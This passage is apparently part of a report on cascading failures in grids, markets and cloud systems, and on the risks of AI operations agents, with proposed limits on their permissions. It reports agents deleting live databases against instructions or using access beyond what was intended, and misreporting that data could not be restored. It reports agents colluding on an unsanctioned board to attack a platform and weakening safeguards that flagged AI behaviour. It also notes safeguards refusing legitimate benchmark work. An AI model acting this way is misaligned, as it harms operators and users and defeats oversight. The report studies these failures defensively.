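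Operators therefore also need a way to cut demand quickly when an unexpected loop appears. In the worked example, they would have to refuse at least 64 per cent of users' requests to bring demand from 700 down to 250, and an assessor should ask them to demonstrate this. The assessor should also check how long a backlog would take to clear. If requests queue during an outage, as email does, this service would need 700/300, or about 2.3, hours to catch up for each hour of complete outage.

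## Testing how automatic controllers react to one another

Loops like the one behind a retry storm can also form between automatic controllers that share a power grid or a market, even if their designers never considered the other controllers. A controller measures something, such as voltage, and acts to bring it back to a target. The action changes the next measurement, an effect engineers call feedback. The controller's gain is how strongly it reacts to an error of a given size, and its delay is the time between a change and its response. A controller with a high gain and a long delay keeps correcting an error after the error is gone.

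### A loop with two controllers

Suppose the voltage at a substation suddenly rises 10 kilovolts (kV) above its target. A controller measures the error every second and corrects 60 per cent of it (a gain of 0.6). Another company may have an identical controller nearby. The table shows the remaining error in kV with up-to-date measurements and with measurements one second old.

| Second | One controller, up to date | Two controllers, up to date | One controller, 1 second old | Two controllers, 1 second old |
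|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −2.0 | −14.0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | −4.4 | −11.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −3.2 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 19.1 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | −10.1 |
| 9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −25.5 |

Either controller would pass a test on its own, even with old measurements, but together they would then produce swings that keep growing. In this example, the combined gain has to stay below 2 with up-to-date measurements, below 1 if they are one second old, and below about 0.62 if they are two seconds old. A company that tests only its own controller can't tell how much of that limit neighbouring controllers already use up.

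In a runaway, each response increases the error that caused it, so the system does not swing back. For example, if high voltage causes a generator that has been holding the voltage down to disconnect, the voltage rises further and the next generator disconnects too.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal involved both kinds of loop, as well as reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Adding reactive power raises voltage, and absorbing it lowers voltage. Long lines that carry little power produce reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when flows fall.

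ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published the official account of the Iberian blackout, *Expert Panel Final Report*, in March 2026. From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage swung back and forth. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* attributes this first oscillation to a faulty control in an inverter, the electronics that connect a solar plant or battery to the grid. A second oscillation, from 12:19 to 12:22, involved the wider European grid.

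Operators followed a procedure agreed between France and Spain. They cut exports to France, changed the operating mode of a direct-current link between the two countries, and connected more lines in southern Spain. This damped the oscillations, but each line now carried less power, so the voltage rose, though it was still within the permitted range.

Operators had also disconnected some reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage dipped during the oscillations. Staff in Spain switch reactors by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. The table combines the panel's times with those in T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) and Digital Substation.

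| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:32 | Several power plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts in total. The voltage on the main 400 kV grid is still below 420 kV |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of wind and solar disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts of solar disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts of wind and solar disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
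| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:23 | The direct-current link to France stops |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

The collapse took about 90 seconds, but only 32 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the blackout. The plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage at the remaining plants. Automatic load shedding started when the frequency fell, but it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Cutting off customers also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

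Several controls that should have held the voltage down were weak or absent. Most renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage, so a plant that reduced its output also absorbed less. Conventional power stations were supposed to respond to the voltage, but some absorbed less than the rules required. The rules did not specify how quickly these stations had to respond, and there was no financial penalty for falling short. Spain also let its 400 kV grid run at up to 435 kV (the limit in Portugal was 420 kV), which left little room before generators began to disconnect.

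Many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections did not comply with requirements. Some plants measured the voltage far from the point where they connected to the grid. Large numbers of solar installations below one megawatt also disconnected, and the local network companies could not see this happening.

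### Blame and the role of renewables

The panel concluded that many factors combined to cause the blackout, and left liability to national authorities. Since 2025, Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, had blamed conventional power stations for failing to control the voltage, and the generating companies had blamed Red Eléctrica's planning. The report contains evidence for both complaints, since some power stations did fall short in controlling the voltage and Red Eléctrica did rely on reactors that staff had to switch by hand.

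The evidence counts against how Spain controlled its renewable plants more than against renewable energy itself. Critics of renewable energy can point to the faulty inverter, the fixed ratio, and the solar and wind plants that disconnected first, but Spanish rules at the time required the fixed ratio, and solar and wind plants can control voltage with existing technology. Spain was also exporting power that morning, so the blackout did not begin with a shortage. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) counts 23 recommendations, 13 of which address the root causes. They include having solar and wind plants actively control voltage.

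The panel explained how the cascade worked better than why particular plants disconnected. T&D World reports that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the early disconnections. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the explanation that the owners said they had no fault recordings.

### Data centres that disconnect together

On 10 July 2024, a grid in northern Virginia lost demand instead of generation. NERC's *Incident Review* (January 2025) describes how a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line at about 7 pm. Automatic equipment disconnects a faulty line and then tries to reconnect it, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so the attempts to reconnect it from both ends of the line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and the voltage fell to between 25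 and 40 per cent of normal.

Data centres protect their computers with batteries that take over during voltage dips, and with backup generators for longer interruptions. Many also have a control that counts dips and, after three within a minute, typically moves the whole site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. In the event described in *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, spread over some 60 connections at 25 to 30 substations.

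When demand disappears, frequency and voltage rise. Here they stayed within safe limits, although operators had to switch equipment to bring the voltage down. The line's reconnection sequence and the data centres' counters had each worked as designed.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes a fault on another 230 kV line in Virginia, after which about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, had never seen such a large transfer. The first 2,970 megawatts switched over in a common-cause failure, because the same voltage dips reached many data centres. PJM attributes a second loss of 1,099 megawatts to the high voltage caused by the first, so that part was a cascade. These findings are preliminary, and the second loss came ten seconds after the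 line's last failed attempt to reconnect, so dip counters may also have contributed.

PJM thinks the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the problem in 2024 was a lack of coordination between two protection schemes. Companies had copied the same designs from site to site, so the sites disconnected together. Savalia's industry would bear much of the cost of new rules, but the 2024 record supports the argument, because most of the lasting loss came from equipment that disconnected sites after counting voltage dips. More tolerant voltage settings would not be enough if the counters stayed in place.

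### Rules for data centres

Regulators started with voluntary measures. In September 2025, NERC sent grid companies recommended practices, and the companies' replies showed that most lacked adequate procedures for data centres. In May 2026, it issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). Companies had to report on seven "essential actions", such as collecting protection settings and installing fault recorders, but did not have to carry them out.

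On 1 August 2026, Texas began requiring large electronic loads to stay connected during voltage disturbances. In July, the federal regulator, FERC, had ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for computing loads by the end of the year. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that these standards would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kV or more. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November. NERC's first standards cover connection requirements and data for models. NERC expects to set minimum times for staying connected in 2027.

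PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) would require a data centre to stay connected for at least a quarter of a second when the voltage is below half of normal, and for two seconds when it is between 80 and 90 per cent. Every dip in July 2024 lasted less than a tenth of a second, so none would on its own have justified disconnecting under this draft. Savalia warns that some existing equipment cannot meet such requirements without a redesign, which can take years.

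### The Flash Crash of 2010

Financial markets provide a better record of interacting algorithms because exchanges log every trade. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the day in a joint report that September.

At 2:32 pm a fund company began selling 75,000 contracts tracking the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program set the rate of sale at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts very briefly, bought some and soon began to resell them, which added to the volume and made the fund's program sell faster.

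Such a loop can grow if contracts are resold often enough. Suppose every contract the fund sells changes hands 12 times within a minute, counting the original sale. The program then sells 0.09 × 12 = 1.08 contracts in the next minute for each one it has just sold. With ten trades, it sells 0.9, and the loop dies away. High volume was a poor measure of demand. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

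At 2:45:28, after a fall of 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds, the exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The timing is strong evidence that the pause helped, though nobody can know what would have happened without it. The pause did not cover individual shares, some of which then traded for as little as a cent or as much as $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

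The regulators' explanation is still disputed. The exchange argued that the fund's sales were too small a share of the market to have caused the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said this had contributed to the crash. The dispute is mainly about what started the fall, and has less bearing on the feedback loop that sped it up.

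A power grid can't stop for five seconds, so grid engineers have to prevent the loop beforehand or disconnect the area it affects.

### What AI controls on the grid

None of the investigations in Spain, Portugal or Virginia attributes a disconnection to AI. Protective relays, generators' voltage regulators, automatic load shedding and dip counters all follow fixed thresholds or formulas. They act in anywhere from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, and engineers have used most of them for decades.

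Grid companies use machine learning mainly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine, to find failing equipment and to advise control-room staff. Machine learning comes closest to direct control in batteries and data centres. Some battery owners let software such as Tesla's Autobidder, which includes machine learning, decide when to buy and sell power, while conventional controls keep the battery within its limits. Google has let an AI system adjust the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018, also within limits set by conventional software. If many batteries used similar bidding software, they might all respond to a price at once, much as the selling programs did in 2010.

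For now, AI affects grid stability mostly through the electricity it uses. Training a large model makes thousands of processors work and pause together, so a site's demand can swing sharply within seconds. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* reports that scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI warned in 2025 that such swings can damage grid equipment. In its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), NERC says it has observed significant oscillations from large loads that leave operators little or no time to respond.

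### Testing controllers together

The most direct test is a joint simulation, which connects models of all the important controllers to one model of the grid. It should use the installed settings and realistic delays. It should also include sequences of faults, since a simulation with one dip would never have triggered the data centres' counters.

A simulation may use the wrong settings if nobody has checked them. NERC (2026) acknowledges that planning studies had not predicted the losses of data-centre demand. On the morning of the Iberian blackout, the operators' calculations showed that the grid could survive the loss of any single component. A model that assumed every generator followed the rules would have left out at least ten of the disconnections that followed. When Texas planners doubt a data centre's settings, they can assume that it will disconnect and stay disconnected if the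 voltage stays below 75 per cent for 20 milliseconds. This deliberately pessimistic assumption gives owners a reason to supply the real figures.

Tests on the finished site can check those figures. NERC recommends raising and lowering the voltage by 10 per cent with the computers running. These changes are far milder than the voltage dips of July 2024, so a site could pass the test and still disconnect in a real fault.

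Disturbance recordings show what equipment did, and engineers can replay an event in their simulation to check whether it produces the same result. The recorders' clocks have to agree closely; the Iberian panel could not establish the exact order of many events because some records were not synchronised well enough. Recordings from the customer's side alone can also mislead, because a move to backup power looks like a success in a data centre's own log.

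Varied protection settings can stop equipment from disconnecting all at once. Suppose ten generators each raise the voltage by 2 kV when they disconnect. If all ten are set to disconnect at 440 kV, they disconnect together. Spacing their limits 1 kV apart doesn't help, because the first loss raises the voltage to 442 kV and disconnects the next two. With limits 3 kV apart, the cascade stops after the first generator. However, the tenth would have to tolerate 467 kV, probably more than its equipment could withstand for long. Engineers therefore also have to reduce the effect of each disconnection, for example by adding equipment that absorbs reactive power automatically. Varied settings should also stay above the required minimum, or the most sensitive generators will disconnect during ordinary disturbances.

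Limits on the rate of change give slower controllers and people time to respond. In Spain, some plants without such limits changed output so quickly that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching equipment on or off. Data centres also need limits when they return to the grid. Egan and Choi (2026) report that FERC has asked PJM whether its rules should cover this.

A rate limit can hide a control loop's instability without removing it. If each of the two controllers in the worked example could change the voltage by no more than 1 kV a second, the swings would stop growing, but the voltage would keep moving between 2 kV too high and 2 kV too low. This system would pass a test that checked only whether the voltage stayed within its permitted range. Rate limits also do not affect protective disconnections, which are instantaneous, and they slow useful corrections as well as harmful ones.

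## Using automated repair and AI agents during incidents

Automated remediation is software that detects a fault and acts to repair it without waiting for a person. Large operators depend on it because at any given time some of their machines are broken. It can restart servers, undo releases and delete data, so a mistaken repair can do more damage than the original fault. Automation could cause large outages well before language models came into use. In December 2021, a failure in Amazon's cloud disrupted Netflix, Disney's theme parks and robot vacuum cleaners. *Amazon says software problem was at root of huge Internet outage* (Soper and Gillum, 2021) reports Amazon's account that an automated program triggered the failure.

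AI operations agents, which are language models with tools to diagnose and change running infrastructure, now do some of this work. They can handle faults that no programmer anticipated, but their actions are harder to predict.

### How a repair can enlarge an incident

A repair has five steps: detect the fault, diagnose it, choose an action, carry it out and verify the result.

Failure detection can produce false alarms. Suppose software checks each of 1,000 servers once a minute and replaces any that fails. If one check in 1,000 wrongly reports a failure, the software replaces about 1,440 healthy servers a day. Waiting for three failed checks in a row would reduce this to about one every two years but delay the response to real failures by two minutes. The two-year figure assumes false alarms are independent. If a congested network delays every check at once, all 1,000 servers fail three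 checks in a row and the software tries to replace them all.

Automated repair software can remove healthy machines just when users need them, as happened with Amazon's load balancers in October 2025. A simple defence is to limit how many machines the software may remove. If 5 per cent of servers normally suffice as spares and 40 per cent suddenly fail their checks, the software should stop removing them and call an engineer, because the check itself or something the servers share is probably at fault. However, if the 40 per cent really have failed, users will keep reaching broken servers.

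A diagnosis that was correct when the software made it can be wrong by the time the software acts, as happened when an old plan emptied DynamoDB's address record. The software should reread the system's state immediately before acting and stop if the state has changed.

Two repair programs can also undo each other's work. Suppose ten servers share a load equally and each is 48 per cent busy. A cost-saving program switches off a server whenever the average is below 50 per cent. This raises the average for the remaining nine to 53 per cent, so a second program, which adds a server whenever the average is above 52 per cent, switches one back on. The cycle repeats indefinitely, although each program works as designed. Raising the second program's limit to 60 per cent would end the cycle.

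Checks on a repair often cover too little. Deleting a queue of waiting messages clears a queue-length alarm but loses the messages. A repair may also disappear at the next restart if the software changed only the running copy of a setting.

### What AI operations agents can do

Amazon announced one such product, the AWS DevOps Agent, in December 2025. Amazon (2025) describes it as an on-call operations team and says that it and two related agents can work for hours or days without intervention. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a research test in which agents could read alerts, logs, measurements and source code. They could also restart services, add servers, undo releases, change settings, and write and install patches. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.

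Agents do well when they face one fault at a time. *SREGym* (Tian et al., 2026) has 90 tasks on live applications and reports that the best agents reached success rates of 72.6 per cent for diagnosis and 78.5 per cent for repair. Repair can score higher because an agent can clear some faults without understanding them, for example with a restart.

Tian and colleagues made the work much harder by injecting about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at any moment. Every two minutes, the agent received the alerts so far and had 110 seconds to act. For each fault, it earned a third of a point for connecting the right alerts, another third for then finding the cause, and the last third for then repairing it. An agent that diagnosed every fault but repaired none would have scored 67 out of 100. Attempting a forbidden action halved the whole score. The best of ten methods scored 41.3, and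 agents almost never finished a repair while the fault was still active.

Few real services have 60 faults in an hour, and each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes before the test removed it. The score is therefore a poor guide to routine on-call work. It is more relevant to a cascade, in which several components fail together and their symptoms overlap. In one of the three applications, 76 per cent of alerts could have come from more than one active fault.

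*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these tests, checks most carefully whether a repair is safe. It broke working copies of three substantial applications, including a chat service with 45 component services, and gave agents an hour for each of 20 tasks. After each attempt, the test kept traffic flowing for three minutes, then restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again. It also failed any agent that damaged protected data or changed something outside the permitted area. Over 3,000 trials, the best model configuration passed 64.3 per cent of the time. Some failures were refusals, where a model's cybersecurity safeguards blocked legitimate work three times in a row.

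Fu and colleagues also cite other studies suggesting that choosing a safe action is a separate problem from finding the cause. In one, 39.5 to 62 per cent of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. In another, on live databases, human administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of cases, while the best automated method safely repaired 17.9 per cent.

These tests provide little evidence about false alarms, because nearly all of them start with something broken. Of the 13 benchmarks that Fu and colleagues compare, only one fully covers cases where the right response is to change nothing, and it uses recorded data. An operator who wants to know how often an agent would try to repair a healthy system has to measure that separately.

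OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), whose main results are given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), reports how agents performed on the company's own work. From 1 August to 18 October, they succeeded without human help in an estimated 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models for users. This fits the pattern in the benchmarks, where agents are better at finding problems than at changing the system. But the tasks differ in difficulty, researchers chose which ones to give the agents, and a failed coding task may go back to a person without causing any harm.

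### Incidents on live systems

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform, when it deleted his company's live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without approval. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it himself. The agent later generated an explanation that it had "panicked", which is weak evidence of the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to NDTV, he also promised a refund and an investigation.

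The Financial Times and Amazon give different accounts of a 13-hour interruption at Amazon in December 2025. The Financial Times, as relayed by GeekWire and citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon says the cause was user error, a role with the wrong permissions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It also says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it.

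Both accounts can be true, because a person's mistake gave Kiro the power to delete the environment, and Kiro then deleted it. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* explains that Kiro normally needs approval from two people, but had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon denies that this outage affected its cloud business, and told GeekWire it happened elsewhere in the company.

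Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, one of which lasted six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

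The April 2026 failure at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, is the best documented because its hosting company, Railway, published the details. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab of Railway explains that the agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer while working on an unrelated problem. The token gave access to the whole account. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its programming interface carried them out at once, and the same command made the backups appear to be gone. PocketOS was down for 30 hours before Railway restored its data. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim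 of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such damage. The count gives no failure rate, because nobody has published the number of agent jobs that went well. In the cases described here, the damage stayed within one company or service and its users and did not spread to other infrastructure.

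Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Microsoft said its November 2026 email outage did not stem from "AI / agents", so it is not among these cases.

### How failure could spread between agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among agents into conflict, collusion and miscoordination. Repair agents mostly share a goal, so miscoordination is the main concern.

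Agents built on the same model may make the same errors. Suppose three agents each misdiagnose 10 per cent of incidents and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong at most 2.8 per cent of the time, but if they always make the same mistakes, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one test, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Using a second company's model as a check therefore helps less than it appears to. The 60 per cent figure comes from exam questions, not incidents. Many operators' agents might make the same harmful change during one incident, which would be a common-cause failure, but this remains a conjecture.

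A wrong report can spread when each agent treats the previous agent's output as fact. If each hand-off preserves the facts 95 per cent of the time and nobody checks, a report has only a 77 per cent chance of being right after five hand-offs. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which models rewrote news articles in a chain and errors accumulated. In the Amazon case, an AI tool passed outdated information from a wiki to an engineer, which is a real example of the first link in such a chain. No public report on an infrastructure outage has yet described a longer one.

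Deliberate attacks can spread further. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that exchanged images, and a single manipulated image corrupted almost all of them.

In the largest real example, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. These agents were not repairing anything, but an operator who runs many agents in parallel should not assume they are independent just because they are supposed to be.

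Competing actions are the least tested of the three. One agent might undo a faulty release while another, whose job is to keep all servers on the latest version, reinstalls it. Ordinary automation can also do this, as in the example with ten servers. The reports on the Replit, Kiro and PocketOS incidents each describe a single agent, so they don't show how often AI agents would undo each other's repairs.

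### The case for using agents

The best argument for agents is that they can speed up diagnosis, which takes up much of a long outage. An agent can search logs from hundreds of services in the time an engineer takes to open the first. Microsoft needed about three hours in November 2026 to work out that missing servers were causing its overload. Cloudflare's engineers spent part of their 2025 outage suspecting an attack.

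Suppose engineers normally take 60 minutes to diagnose a fault. An agent offers a diagnosis in 5 minutes, and the engineers take another 5 to check it. If the agent is right 72.6 per cent of the time, as in SREGym, and the engineers start from scratch when it is wrong, the average diagnosis time falls to about 26 minutes. The agent would save time on average even if it were right only one time in five. A convincing wrong answer can take longer than 5 minutes to rule out, but at 72.6 per cent accuracy, each wrong answer would have to waste about two extra hours on average to cancel the benefit.

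An agent can provide this benefit without permission to change anything. A read-only agent can still be wrong, but it can't delete a database. The case for letting agents act alone is weaker, because the best configuration in Incident-Arena had a pass rate of 64 per cent. That case is strongest for small, reversible repairs when nobody is available.

### Limits on what agents may do

A database or cloud service has to block forbidden actions itself, because instructions to the model are not enough. Lemkin's agent deleted the database despite an order to change nothing, and Fu and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents with vague instructions overstepped a boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs.

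**Narrow permissions** let an agent change only what its task requires. The agent should have its own account rather than inherit its operator's access, as Kiro did. Railway offered tokens limited to one project, but its design made it easy to create a token that covered everything. Narrow permissions also prevent some good repairs, because the agent may not have permission to change what caused the fault.

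**Action budgets** limit how much an agent can do in a given time. For example, an agent might be allowed to restart at most 2 per cent of the servers before waiting for them to become healthy. All agents and repair programs should share one budget, since ten agents with 2 per cent each could restart a fifth of the servers at once. A shared budget also needs a lock, so that only one agent or program changes a given service at a time.

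Reversible steps give people a chance to correct a mistake. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including those made through its API, and delays the deletion of backups too. An agent should need approval for any action that can't be reversed, however small, such as sending a payment.

**Approval for wide changes** means that a person must approve any change the agent wants to make to many machines. The request should state how many machines and customers the change affects and how to undo it. Someone who has to approve every restart will probably stop reading the requests, so it is better to require approval only for wide or permanent changes. During a fast outage, even a short wait for approval prolongs the damage. Operators can reduce the delay by approving certain repairs in advance, such as returning a single cell to its last working release.

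Agents should also be unable to change the limits or the monitoring that enforces them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

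## Keeping enough spare capacity and time for people to act

A person who has to approve or stop an automatic repair can help only if the failure leaves enough time. An assessor can check this by comparing two clocks, both of which start at the first sign of trouble that staff could have seen. One runs until the damage is irreversible, as when a region goes dark or a firm has lost its capital. The other runs until people have dealt with the problem. They can stop the failure only if

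time to notice + understand + decide + act < time until irreversible damage

The times below come from the investigators' or operators' own accounts, except the start of Microsoft's worldwide collapse, which Infoblox measured from outside.

| Incident | Time available | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | 32 seconds from the first large disconnection to the blackout | Had no time to switch equipment by hand |
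| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Almost none once a machine had the file | Withdrew the file after 78 minutes |
| Texas, February 2021 | 9 minutes before many more generators would disconnect | Cut enough demand in time |
| Ohio, August 2003 | 60 minutes from the first key line failure to the last chance | Took 36 minutes to realise their computers had failed, and never cut demand |
| Microsoft email, 12 November 2026 | 75 minutes from the first alert to the worldwide collapse | Took 3 hours to work out what was causing the overload |
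| Knight Capital, August 2012 | 89 minutes from the first warning to the first faulty trades | Missed the warnings, then took 45 minutes to stop the trades |

Nine minutes was enough for the operators in Texas because they knew what was wrong and had a prepared response, while the operators in Ohio had neither advantage and could not respond adequately even with an hour.

### The North American blackout of August 2003

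On 14 August 2003, tens of millions of people in the United States and Canada lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *August 14th Blackout*, traced the start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid.

Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. The system had no alarm for this failure, so the operators took the silence to mean that all was well. At 14:41 the server running the software failed. Automatic failover moved the still-stalled program to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff received automatic pages about both servers. They restarted the first one by 15:08 and thought they had fixed it, but they did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen.

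The grid was still secure at 15:05. The investigators simulated more than 800 possible failures from that moment, and none would have pushed a line or a voltage past its limit. Then a major line touched an overgrown tree and disconnected, although it was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. Its power moved to other lines. Industry rules gave operators 30 minutes to make the grid secure again after such a loss, but a second line hit a tree 26 minutes later, at 15:32, and a third hit one at 15:41.

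Other people noticed the trouble. A neighbouring utility rang at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a line that had briefly disconnected, and FirstEnergy's operators replied that they had seen no alarm. Staff at a nuclear plant reported voltage spikes. The regional coordinator, MISO, could not give early warning because its model of the grid was not working for most of the afternoon, at first because an analyst had forgotten to switch its automatic runs back on. A FirstEnergy operator finally told the computer staff at 15:42 that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers".

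The investigators concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, more than a fifth of the area's peak that year, could have averted the blackout if operators had done it before a fourth major line tripped at 16:05:57. That gave them 24 minutes after they realised that their computers had failed. But the investigators thought it might already have been too late by 15:46, which would have left only four minutes. FirstEnergy was unprepared in either case, because it had no automatic load shedding, could disconnect few customers remotely, and had never trained its operators for emergencies on a simulator. Seven minutes after the fourth line tripped, the cascade was over and more than 508 generating units had shut down.

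### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which the American broker Knight Capital neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes a fault in the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Staff saw the problem almost at once but did not understand it.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the program's eight servers, a few at a time. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held code for a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched this function on. The old function should have stopped once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades and not retested the rest.

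When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Starting at 8:01, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the program and an error in the old function. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. At the average rate that morning, the faulty trades would have passed that limit in less than a second. The limit did not stop any orders, and the monitoring screen neither displayed it nor raised an alarm.

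Knight's staff looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. They could have disconnected the program without understanding the fault, but the company had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

### Why automation leaves people out of practice

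Better training might have helped in both cases, but automation makes skills harder to maintain. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to operators. Operators therefore get the rare and confusing cases, with little routine work to keep them in practice. A once-skilled operator who has watched a reliable machine for years may be no more capable than a beginner when they have to take over, and these situations call for more skill than usual.

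Operators who suddenly have to take over from an automatic system also lack context. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A sudden takeover leaves no time for this. On-call engineers could end up in the same position if AI operations agents deal with the easy incidents.

People cannot keep their attention on a screen for more than about half an hour when little happens on it, so they need alarms. Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm system failed. When the one at FirstEnergy failed, nobody in the control room reported it for almost an hour and a half. One remedy is to send a test alarm every minute and have a separate device sound if one does not arrive.

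Bainbridge recommended regular manual control or simulator practice, and thought that operators of the most reliable automated systems might need the most training, because they intervene so rarely. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training has to cover general strategies as well as set responses. Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies, mostly of industrial plants and aircraft, and did not test these remedies. A later review of case studies, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, concluded that the problems remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

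### How spare capacity buys time

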